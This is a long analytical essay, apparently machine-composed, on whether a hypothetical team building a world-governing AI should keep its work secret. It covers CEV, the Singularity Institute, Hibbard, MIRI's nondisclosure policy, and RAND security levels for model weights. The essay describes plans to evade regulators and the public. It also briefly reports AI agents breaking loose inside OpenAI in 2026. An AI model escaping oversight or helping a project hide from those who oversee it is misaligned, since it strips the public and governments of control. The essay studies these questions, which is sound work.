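# Secrecy and openness in projects to build an AI that would govern the world

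## What the team could hide, and from whom

One proposal is to let a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, govern the world on everybody's behalf. No electorate would have voted for a developer's project to build such a system, and no state or international body would have asked for it. The developer would defend the project by saying that the AI treats all people alike, including its makers. Long before the AI governed anything, the developer would have to decide how much of its work to show, and to whom. Secrecy might protect the project from people who would copy it, take it over or rush to finish first. It would also leave everyone else with only the developer's word that the AI will be fair.

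The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute, a small research organization in San Francisco, is the best-known plan for an AI that would govern the world. Company heads today speak against that aim. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 2026) reported a quarrel among AI leaders over whether people should willingly step aside for such systems. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The team described below is therefore hypothetical.

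A *world-governing AI* is an AI capable enough to set and enforce the basic rules of world affairs, acting on its own judgment rather than on orders. The nearest established concept is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined that agency as able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a dictatorship could be a singleton. Such an AI might be almost undetectable in daily life, because it could limit itself to enforcing a few background conditions such as security, without running services such as hospitals.

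The words "on its own judgment" distinguish this AI from two other designs in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, the oracle and the genie. According to *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading-group summary of one chapter, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts by itself in pursuit of long-range objectives. The definition also needs the capability because an AI that worked unsupervised in an office would count as a sovereign too. With a genie, outsiders would worry about who gives the commands. A sovereign takes no commands after launch, so outsiders would have to examine what its makers built into it beforehand, including any hidden way for them to regain control.

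An *impartiality claim* is a team's statement that its AI will give everyone's interests or wishes equal standing, without favouring its makers. The best-known proposal for what such an AI would do is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), under which it would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. CEV would make corrections of this kind, and much larger ones, for all of humanity, and act where the results agree. Yudkowsky's sketch takes into account how strong and settled wishes are, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%.

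Yudkowsky would give the programmers no bigger vote than anyone else, and would enforce this by deleting the adviser's own name from any advice. A man who thinks he should own the world could recommend a general principle, but not one that mentions him. Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers would still shape the outcome, since somebody has to write the procedure that the AI starts from. He would even let them reject a result and start again from a different procedure, perhaps three tries in all, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). He calls it gerrymandering to keep trying versions until one suits the team especially well. Someone who reads only the published description of the procedure can't tell how many versions the team tried.

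A modern AI system is a large neural network, and its *weights* are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without having to train it. *Algorithms* are the methods a developer uses to design and train the network. They are harder to keep secret than weights, because employees remember them when they change jobs, but a rival that learned them would still have to train its own model. A *lead* is the amount of time by which the most advanced project is ahead of the next.

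### A team with nine months

Suppose a team of 500 people inside an AI company has a working world-governing AI. The team's nearest rival is nine months behind. The team still needs six months of safety work to check whether the AI follows the impartial rule and to repair it if it does not. The team could not have done this work earlier because it depends on the details of the finished system. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom 2017) also uses a figure of six months to show why a leading developer may need to be able to pause.

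If the team works in secret, its lead is three months longer than the safety work requires. It can therefore disclose information that shortens the lead by up to three months and still finish the work in time. But if rivals learn enough to cut the lead to five months, the team can't finish before a rival catches up. It can then launch with a month of the work undone, or finish the work and launch a month after a rival that may have done none.

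That calculation leaves out what outsiders might contribute. Bostrom suggests that safety could gain more from outside participation than performance does, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether an AI is safe than about whether it works. Let *L* be the lead and *S* the remaining safety work, both in months. Let *d* be the lead that disclosure costs and *h* the safety work that outside help saves. The work fits if

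*L* − *d* ≥ *S* − *h*.

With *L* = 9 and *S* = 6, the team can disclose as long as *d* exceeds *h* by no more than three months. In the case above *d* is four, so outside help would have to save at least one month. Nobody knows *d* or *h* in advance, and much of the disagreement about openness comes from different guesses about them.

Nine months is a long lead by recent standards. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, catch up with closed ones in a few months. A well-funded competitor with its own unpublished methods would presumably be even closer behind.

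### Ten things to show or hide

Treating disclosure as a single act, as this report has so far, is too crude. Bostrom describes openness as having many dimensions, each of which comes in degrees. He says a project can be open about its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, goals, plans and governance. At the most open extreme, he imagines a laboratory with webcams and microphones always on, so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings.

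The 500-person team could publish or hide the scientific ideas behind the AI, the source code that trains and runs it, and the data it learned from. It could do the same with its safety techniques, which are its methods for testing and constraining the AI, and with the AI's capabilities, meaning what the AI can do now and perhaps what the team expects it to do next. The team could also disclose or hide its goal of impartial rule, its plans for when and how the AI would take charge, and its governance, meaning who inside the company can launch the AI, alter it or call it off.

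For a project like this one, the list also needs to include the AI's weights and the project's existence. A developer can withhold the weights even after publishing the science and the code. Bostrom was writing about laboratories that everyone knew existed, but a team that means to build a world government may want to keep its existence secret.

Some of these ten things cannot be disclosed without revealing others. Any disclosure that people can trace to the team reveals that the project exists, and anyone who can run the weights can measure the system's capabilities. But a team can reveal its goal while saying almost nothing about its algorithms, and Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, bases a proposal on that separation. She divides information about AI development into technical (papers, data, code) and strategic (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards), and then looks for technical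 pieces that a developer could safely release. Her example is the objective function, the part of the code that states what the system is to optimize. The team would publish that part and keep secret the optimizer, which does the optimizing. Outsiders could then judge whether the objective represents society's values without learning how to build the AI.

The proposal works best for a system whose goal is written in readable code. A neural network may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. Daniel Kokotajlo discusses this failure in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), and thinks developers cannot yet reliably detect it even in their own models. The 500-person team could therefore publish its objective in good faith and still be wrong about the system's actual goal.

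### Rivals, governments, experts and the public

Kokotajlo, whose group forecasts the course of AI, expects that the leaders of a human-level AI project would hide it for some months, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing faster, and opponents at home or abroad shutting it down. He still expects them to tell the White House, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might close it, while one who already knew would be inclined to see the whistleblower as a traitor. His precedent is the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

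The same could happen with AI. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights of a leading American model. Rivals and foreign governments may in any case know more than the public does. Kokotajlo guesses that a new capability usually exists inside a company for three to nine months before the company announces it.

A company can show outside experts what it withholds from everyone else. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the company's risk report, some results of internal monitoring, and a version of the report with five passages that the public version omits. The public then relies on the experts' word about the withheld material. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot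 assessment with four AI companies, METR told readers that it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it marked.

The table lists what each audience could do to the 500-person team and what it would need to see to judge the impartiality claim.

| Audience | What it could use against the project | What it would need to judge the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Science, code, data and weights, to catch up; capabilities, to decide how hard to race | Goals and governance, to see whether they lose everything if the team wins |
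| Home government | Existence, capabilities and plans, to know when and where to step in | Goals, governance, and tests by its own specialists |
| Foreign governments | The same facts, to threaten or sabotage; weights and code, to copy | Tests by specialists who do not answer to the team's home government |
| Outside experts | Little by themselves, though they may leak what they see | Safety techniques, data, code, and access to the AI |
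| The public | Existence and plans, to organize opposition | Goals, governance, and a verdict from experts it trusts |

The choice is hardest when there are strong reasons both to share something and to hide it. Experts need close access to the AI to test it, but its weights are what a thief would most want. Disclosing the team's goals seems harmless by comparison, and Bostrom generally welcomes it, though he had in mind goals that attract a wide range of people. Disclosing a plan to govern the world without asking people first might instead provoke a government into stopping the project.

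### The dilemma

The conflict between secrecy and openness can be stated as a short argument that uses three terms. *Theft* means copying the model weights, code or ideas without permission. *Seizure* means a government, an owner or a group of insiders taking control of the project. *Racing* means cutting safety work to finish before a rival.

1. Disclosure invites theft, seizure or racing.
2. Without disclosure, nobody outside can check the impartiality claim.
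3. An unchecked claim gives outsiders no good reason to accept the AI's rule.
4. So the team must accept either danger or distrust.

A team might accept distrust because a sufficiently powerful AI could enforce its rules anyway, but the people in whose name it governed would then have no better reason to obey it than to obey a conqueror. Distrust could also hurt the project before launch, since a government that suspects its purpose might act against it without waiting for proof.

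Premise 1 combines predictions about different people, so one section covers theft and seizure and another covers racing. The section on outside checking covers premise 2 and the part of premise 3 about evidence, which is whether outsiders could have good reason for trust without an inspection. The rest of premise 3 is a moral question about what people are owed before someone sets up a government over them, and it belongs with the ethics of preparing such a government in secret.

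Even if all three premises are true, the inference to the conclusion can be challenged because it assumes that the information outsiders need to check the claim is the same information that is dangerous to disclose. With ten kinds of information and five audiences, the team has fifty separate disclosure decisions, and it can make each one now or later. The dilemma holds only if every combination of disclosures that would let outsiders check the claim includes something too dangerous to reveal to that audience at that time. The sections on partial and delayed disclosure discuss whether any combination avoids this problem.

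## The Singularity Institute's change from open source to private research

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that he had published a plan for reaching smarter-than-human AI by 2010. He and two others founded the Singularity Institute half a year later. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building a *seed AI*, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesigns itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next. The finished mind was to have enough power to prevent catastrophe and take "the next step into the future". An AI that could stop any catastrophe on Earth would need much of a government's power, though Yudkowsky did not call it a government. He expected nanotechnology to produce weapons that could kill everyone, so he was in a hurry to build the AI first.

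### Open code and open books

Yudkowsky wanted the AI's core architecture to be open source, mainly because he thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build. Volunteers had built the Linux operating system, and they might do the same for AI if the code were open. He rejected venture capital because he expected that an investor would probably insist on a private architecture, leaving the project with ten full-time developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers.

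He also saw openness as a safeguard against the institute's own board of directors. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the engineers tell the board they have a working seed AI, and the board loses its nerve or starts meddling with the design. The engineers could then leave together and start a new institute, because the code would be public and their contracts would let them go without penalty. The old institute would publish its accounts and salaries so that others could copy how it worked. Departing staff could also take private material such as contact lists, though perhaps only if ten of them asked jointly. He thought secrecy usually benefits only the people who keep the secret, and that donors more readily trust an organization that publishes its accounts.

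This safeguard protected the engineers from their own board but gave the public no say in how the AI would be programmed. Yudkowsky regarded that as an engineering question, and he didn't want a board, a government or even a worldwide vote to settle it. He feared that if people came to see it as a political question, they would ask who had given the engineers the right to decide. Outsiders could have read the code and learned a good deal about what the AI would do, but they could have acted on that knowledge only by copying the code and starting their own project.

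Yudkowsky would have protected the project against seizure by its board with a licence that let worried engineers leave with the code. The same licence would have let anyone else take the code, including a rival or a hostile government, without having to steal it.

### Finishing before the public noticed

The plan also involves a good deal of secrecy. Yudkowsky expected many people to react badly to the idea of superhuman AI, and he wanted the project to be ready to fight or evade regulation. He suggested keeping copies of everything in several countries and moving the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. If there were a complete ban, he proposed replacing the public, centralized project with an anonymous one, in which programmers would submit encrypted code under protected identities. He had already given up the idea of running the final program on computers across the internet,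 mainly because regulators and protesters could easily have targeted it. He also declined to name the laws that might force the project abroad.

He thought the United States was unlikely to ban AI research completely unless it became a major public issue. If the project could finish without that happening, he wrote, "I think maybe we should." But he doubted that it could. He thought the idea was so powerful that someone else would spread it if his group did not, so the ethics of leaving ordinary people out seemed somewhat moot to him.

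He called his rule for articles aimed at newcomers "invariance under the whole story". A writer could leave out the most alarming parts, such as AIs rebuilding the solar system molecule by molecule, as long as the benefits, risks and moral issues stayed the same in outline. Someone who later read the full account should not feel that they had been lied to. But a newspaper reader who never looked up the full account would still not know what the project intended to do.

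Yudkowsky needed outsiders to write code and donate money, but he feared giving them a vote. He could hope to get their help without giving them one only while hardly anyone took the project seriously. If the open code had come close to working, a thousand volunteers would have known, and governments would have heard soon afterwards.

### A private team

The institute gave up the open-source plan within a year of its founding. Yudkowsky added a note to the plan, in a version he last changed in April 2001, saying that a private research team would instead design the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and that it might take fewer resources than he had thought. The open-source strategy would remain a fallback if the problem turned out to be harder.

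He mentions neither theft nor misuse in that explanation. He had wanted openness mainly as a source of labour, and he dropped it once he expected to need less. But his argument about the board did not depend on how many programmers the project needed. A board can interfere with a small private team as easily as with a large public project, and without a public copy of the code, engineers who leave can take less of the work with them. He proposes no replacement for the safeguard of public code in the note. OpenAI later also moved away from publishing its work, though for other reasons.

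A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a later post by the institute, faulted Yudkowsky for expecting a small group to write a self-improving AI by itself. The commenter thought he had dismissed neural networks and underrated the importance of computing power. The need for computing power also makes secrecy harder. A few programmers with a rented supercomputer might hope to stay unnoticed, but companies now train the leading systems in large data centres, and their investors and chip suppliers know that the projects exist.

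Yudkowsky also abandoned a more basic assumption, that a more intelligent mind would be more moral. The institute had started out hoping to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI on that basis, but by about 2003 he had concluded that an AI's goals would depend on how people built it. If intelligence had guaranteed good conduct, a thief who finished the code first would have done no harm. But if the goals depended on the builders, it mattered a great deal who they were, and outsiders had a reason to worry about the institute's own team.

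### CEV as an answer to distrust

Yudkowsky's 2004 CEV proposal was partly an answer to that worry. It aimed, among other things, to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's starting procedure. If an AI will carry out its programmers' wishes, every government and religion has a reason to want its own programmers to build it. CEV gives the programmers no more say than anyone else, so a group that accepted the design would gain nothing by replacing them.

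The proposal improves on the 2000 plan. In that plan, Yudkowsky asked who should decide how to program the final AI. His first answer was "Well, me, of course", and his more general answer was whoever understood the AI best.

Whether this removes the motive to fight depends on what outsiders believe. Imagine a government that is thinking of seizing the project. The outcome is worth 1 to it if it runs the AI itself, *c* if the AI really carries out CEV, and 0 if the AI secretly serves its makers. The government gives probability *q* to the team's honesty and competence. An attempted seizure succeeds with probability *w* and costs *k*, and a failed attempt leaves the project as it was. If the government does nothing, it expects *qc*. If it makes the attempt, it expects *w* + (1 − *w*)*qc* − *k*. So the attempt pays when

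*w*(1 − *qc*) > *k*.

Suppose the government likes CEV almost as much as its own rule, so that *c* is 0.8, and that *w* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.1. If the government trusts the team completely, the left side is 0.04 and it leaves the project alone. If it thinks there is an even chance that the team is lying or mistaken, the left side is 0.12 and it attacks, even though the design is the same. Even a government that trusts the team completely would gain from seizing the project if it prefers its own rule to CEV and *k* is small enough.

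Publishing the design does little to raise *q*, because a team that meant to rule the world itself could publish the same text. But an engineer who found a different procedure in the code could use the published one to show how the leaders had broken their word, if the engineer was willing to speak. In the 2000 plan, Yudkowsky had hoped to put committed believers at the top of the project, partly so that they would not lose their nerve on the day of the launch. People chosen for their commitment may be slow to report their colleagues.

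### Hibbard's case for transparency

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that a good design could not replace inspection. His *Open Source AI* (2008) compared the people who build AI to elected officials and company directors. All of them are *agents*, people who make decisions on behalf of others, and any agent may be tempted to serve himself. Societies limit that temptation by letting people see what their agents do. The designers of superhuman AI, and the people who control their budgets, would affect everyone's interests more than any official does. Hibbard concluded that they are humanity's agents whether they like it or not, and that law and public opinion should treat them as such. He thought this required an open-source design.

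The comparison is imperfect because voters choose their representatives and shareholders can dismiss directors, while nobody appointed the institute's researchers. Hibbard knew that the law did not recognize AI designers as humanity's agents, and he argued that it should. But his reasoning about temptation doesn't depend on the law. The more someone can gain by betraying the people affected, the less those people should rely on his word, and few gains would be larger than control of a superhuman AI.

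Hibbard also wanted many people to look for errors. Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly to humans while it rewrote itself. The AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove something only about the AI's intentions. Hibbard sided with Legg because an AI has to carry out its intentions with physical parts. This standard may be too strict, since programmers often prove things about software on the assumption that the computer works as specified. But Hibbard's case for publication holds even if Yudkowsky was right. Proposed proofs often contain mistakes that other mathematicians find after publication, and outsiders would have to see the finished design to check that it meets the proof's conditions.

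Supporters of secrecy can point to nuclear weapons, whose details governments have kept secret, arguably to everyone's benefit. Hibbard replied that the people who hold nuclear secrets have good reasons not to use the weapons, because a nuclear war would destroy the economy that supports them and they would lose their legitimacy. A small group that used superhuman AI for itself would become more powerful without destroying anything it needed. It could also use the AI to stop anyone else from building one, which is much harder to do with a bomb.

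This is a strong argument against trusting a secret project, but it is also a reason for secrecy. If people can gain so much from using AI selfishly, someone who stole the design would benefit too. Hibbard recognized that malicious or incompetent people could use an open design to build harmful AIs. He answered that benign and competent people should build better ones first and use them to prevent the harmful ones. In his plan, democratic governments would lead this effort because they controlled more technological resources than any other institution and an informed public would keep their intentions good.

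Hibbard expected AI to progress gradually up to human level, so that people would get used to talking computers and household robots and start a serious political debate. He thought years or even decades might then pass before an explosive rise in intelligence, because a mind has to learn from experience in the world. He was largely right about the first stage, since people did meet weaker talking AIs before anything superhuman. But gradual progress helps the public only if they can see it. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post written a year after the book of that name, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, and the company did not give even a partial account until the end of July. Also, companies rather than governments build the leading systems. Open designs would show every competitor how far the others had got,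 and in a later model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, this knowledge is itself a danger.

Hibbard's evidence from his own career is weaker. He had released three open-source programs for displaying scientific data, beginning with Vis5D in 1989, and found their users generous and helpful. He called this evidence anecdotal, and Vis5D's users had little reason to behave badly because the program could not have helped them seize power.

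Hibbard found the Singularity Institute puzzling. He wrote that its leader, Yudkowsky, had expressed contempt for politics, and cited two texts as evidence. One was the CEV proposal, which Yudkowsky had written partly to make the project acceptable. Yet Yudkowsky also held that AI designers must follow strict constraints. Hibbard asked who would enforce them if governments did not, and whether the institute meant to take control of the world before governments could react. He noted that the institute was putting considerable effort into publicity and that, under its new research director, Ben Goertzel, it was sponsoring an open-source AI project. The institute had therefore not entirely given up open development in 2008.

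### Whether to tell the public

Similar questions came up on LessWrong, a community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. In 2011 a user started the discussion *Self-improving AGI* by asking whether people who hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the broad abilities of a human, should stop talking about it. He wrote that talk did no harm while most people regarded AGI as science fiction, but that once robots became common, the public might start to believe the warnings and turn against the project. He preferred public apathy to antagonism, and proposed a "semi-covert" international effort, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would pretend to be building an AI of roughly human ability.

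He reasoned that if public consent matters in itself, the builders must inform people all over the world and win a majority, which he thought impossible. If it does not, he argued, public opinion is only something to manage, and informing people who would say no makes the project harder. He also claimed that large numbers of Americans rejected evolution, and he thought this showed that the public would never vote for superhuman AI. Another participant responded to this claim, but thought it showed that people will believe almost anything if someone repeats an attractive explanation for long enough.

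The most substantial objection was that secrecy would make the AI less safe. One commenter argued that code improves when more people read it, and that cryptographers distrust any system whose design is unpublished. Secret teams would also fail to warn each other of mistakes. If three teams each discovered a different way to make an AI that looks friendly but isn't, each would know to avoid only one of the three unless they shared their findings. The commenter added that if outsiders caught the builders lying once, they would doubt everything else the builders said, and that the essay had made its author a liability to any future project.

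The author agreed with the points about code and shared warnings, and added that if someone leaked the AI's real purpose, the backlash would be "absolutely fatal". Even without a leak, the builders would have to introduce the AI in some way that was not "an unconsenting takeover of planet earth". He had no solution, and his CERN model made a leak more likely, because a project backed by many nations would have to tell many people what it was for.

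The institute's position was more moderate. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, explained in early 2013 that it decided case by case whether to keep research secret, and that he was about to meet Yudkowsky and others to discuss one result. The institute would discuss questions in public when the *information hazard*, the risk of harm from spreading true information, was low. Muehlhauser did not expect the institute's design to be ahead of its competitors' designs. He hoped instead to build good relations with the leading AI developers and share safety work with them.

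This changed the purpose of secrecy. A team that expects to finish first might hide its work to protect its own launch, but once an organization expects somebody else to finish first, it hides results to avoid helping a careless developer.

### Non-disclosure by default

The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At that time, staff published their results unless they found a reason to withhold them, which they judged case by case. In November 2018 Nate Soares (2018), by then its executive director, announced that most new results would stay inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety.

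The research was meant to remove basic confusions about how to give an AI a chosen goal. Soares could not tell whether the answers would also help people build more powerful AI. He compared the research to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors, which makes a computer's results more reliable without making the computer faster, so anyone who discovers it can safely publish. Probability theory can't identify a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the methods that can. A theory of safe AI might turn out like either, and nobody could say in advance which, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. He conceded that the worry would matter less if human-level AI was already close, because the institute's ideas would then have no time to influence how others built it.

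Soares was at least as concerned about the researchers' own thinking. Staff who expected to publish had begun to avoid ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. At institute retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, they reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers later. The evidence consists of reports by Soares and other researchers of how they felt, and does not measure how much more they discovered. These researchers also already took the dangers seriously.

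Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. He compared the institute's unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, which ran to hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. In his view, other scientists could wait for the equations. The policy also allowed the institute to share a result only with other closed safety groups, or with a project that had good security and a commitment to the common good.

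He expected substantial drawbacks. The institute would get less criticism from other scientists and would find it harder to recruit. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money. Like the outsiders in the dilemma, they had to judge a project by its makers' description of it, though they had much less at stake.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, was more sympathetic and thought the step useful "if only so that it generates data" about what happens when an AI research organization takes it.

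The results gave little evidence about the effects of secrecy. By 2020 the institute's leaders had become pessimistic about whether its existing research would succeed in time. Secrecy may have slowed the work by shutting out critics, or the problem may have been too hard. Outsiders could not have known which, and in 2018 they could not have checked whether the research was as promising as Soares believed. The institute was open about the policy itself, however. It published the rule, the reasons for it and a list of drawbacks, so readers knew what kind of research was being withheld and why.

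### From building superintelligence to opposing it

After the success of ChatGPT, the institute shifted much of its effort in 2023 from research to public argument. MIRI's communications strategy for 2024 aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, worldwide. In *The Problem* (2024), its researchers said they expected "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone built smarter-than-human AI this decade. MIRI has not rejected superintelligence permanently, but it still considers a halt to all AI development the only reasonable response to the danger until researchers have solved the problem of giving such systems the right goals.

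The institute has also reversed its attitude to the public. Yudkowsky had once hoped to finish before superhuman AI became a political issue, but in November 2026 the institute launched an advertising campaign to make it one. In *rcc's Shortform*, the forum user rcc (2026) quoted the institute's chief executive as saying that "the public never agreed to the risks" of the race to superintelligence. The user complained that the advertisement neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it would be dangerous.

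The institute has also designed a system of inspection that would stop a project like the one it planned in 2001. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would sign first. The treaty would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount. States would have to protect whistleblowers and gather all but small groups of AI chips into monitored sites. If nothing else worked, they could attack a facility that was developing superintelligence. Moving the institute's project to another country, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2000, would be much harder if that country had signed.

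Hibbard had rejected nuclear secrecy as a model for AI. The proposed treaty bases its inspections on nuclear arms control and adopts some of the secrecy too. It would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, and the proposal cites as a precedent the American doctrine that some nuclear information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Developers of larger permitted models would have to report their code and data to an international technical body and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The same body could test new models, but it would keep the details secret unless its director thought that releasing them would reduce the risk of human extinction. Everyone else would see summaries at most. They would still have to trust the inspectors, but the inspectors would come from two rival governments, each with a reason to expose cheating by the other.

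## Whether secrecy protects a project from theft and seizure

Under MIRI's proposed treaty, inspectors would keep the details of a developer's work to themselves, but the world would still know that the project existed. The developer would have *security*, which stops people from taking what a project has, but little *secrecy*, which stops them from learning that the project exists or how far it has got. The 500-person team could likewise announce its project and guard the weights, as a bank publishes its address and keeps its money in a vault. Anyone arguing for secrecy therefore has to show that it would add to the protection the guards already provide.

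The risk of theft is the chance that a capable thief learns of the project and tries to rob it, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Secrecy lowers the first and security lowers the second, but good security needs outsiders. The American policy research organization RAND (2024) set out five levels of protection for model weights. The second level already includes external reviews and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. At the third, an elite outside team studies the system's design and code and tries to break in. The fifth would probably require help from a government's security services. A secret team must either do without these people or tell them about the project.

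Suppose an attacker is certain to try to steal from a team that works openly with government help, and has a 30% chance of success. Against a hidden team without that help, an attempt would succeed 80% of the time. Hiding then reduces the risk only if it lowers the chance of an attempt below 37.5%. These figures are invented, but they show that hiding can make theft more likely if thieves have other ways of finding the team.

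### What a thief gains

According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights and enough computers needs only the model's architecture, the arrangement of the network that the weights fit into, to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). Training GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, had reportedly cost $78 million.

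Such a theft would immediately end the 500-person team's nine-month lead. The thief could also retrain the AI to serve him, which would take far less work than building it. If he stole it while the team was still doing its six months of safety work, he would have a system as powerful and as untested as the team's, and he might not intend to test it.

Stolen methods are less useful to a thief at first than stolen weights, but may be more useful later. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that stolen weights provide one AI, whereas a stolen method can improve every AI the thief builds afterwards. To benefit, the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers, though a thief without them could sell the method to someone better equipped. The study cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved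 the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole nine months' worth of the team's methods could match its AI with slightly less than half the computing power it would otherwise need. A theft of weights therefore erases the team's whole lead, whereas a theft of methods erases part of it, depending on the rival's resources.

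Ideas are harder to guard than weights, however. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few machines and watch for large transfers, but its methods are in its code, documents, messages and employees' heads. Experts at a workshop for the 2026 study said even the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The study lists 44 ways to steal such ideas. The experts thought attackers at every level of skill could exploit people, including employees who talk too freely.

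Outsiders can also work out some methods by studying a product. For example, once companies sold models that reason at length before answering, competitors could see that the approach worked. A team can prevent this by not releasing a product, but it doesn't have to hide the project to do that.

### How well laboratories guard their weights

RAND's two lowest security levels consist mainly of ordinary good practice, such as strong passwords and up-to-date software, and Level 2 does not cover threats from employees. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hacking groups, the kind the most capable countries can carry out more than a hundred times a year. Level 5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations those countries give top priority.

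The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at level 3 to four at level 4 and eight at level 5. At level 5, weights that are not being used to serve customers stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level. Some of the 32 experts it interviewed thought that level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. The experts also disagreed about whether a company had to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer.

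Laboratories have tightened their security since then. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began applying a stricter standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly to prevent the theft of weights. Anthropic numbers its levels differently from RAND. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* noted that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, but expressed doubt that the company would manage this before AI was greatly speeding up AI research. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than RAND's level 4.

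In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly level 3, which is not enough against a well-resourced state. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published the same year, turns RAND's top level into requirements for data centres, but it protects only those built to meet them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the facilities needed to guard ideas at the top level can take years to build and accredit. A team with a nine-month lead would need to have started building them long before it had anything worth stealing.

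### Known cases of theft and copying

By 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which somebody had irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. It cited news reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In 2023 a hacker also reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. They could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off.

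Some companies copy a model without breaking in. In *distillation*, a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Anthropic's September 2026 threat report on misuse of its models named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories accused of copying them. Distillation requires access to the model, so nobody could distill an AI that only the 500-person team can use. Here again, denying customers access protects the AI, whether or not they know it exists.

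The attacks on Fireworks, a Californian company that runs AI systems for other businesses, suggest that even a well-hidden project could have its data stolen by chance. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, described two break-ins within a month. In the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, used that access to get into the machines, ran their own program and took datasets and other AI-related material. A secret project might well rent machines from the same sort of provider, and criminals who broke in could take its data without knowing beforehand that it was there.

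All these victims were well-known companies, but that is weak evidence that secrecy prevents theft. A secret project that lost its weights would be unlikely to announce it, so the public record cannot show how often such projects are robbed. The 500-person team also works inside an AI company, and thieves who want that company's best model will try to steal it whether or not they know what the team plans to do with it. The chance *a* is therefore already close to 1, and secrecy can do little to lower it.

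### What a government could take

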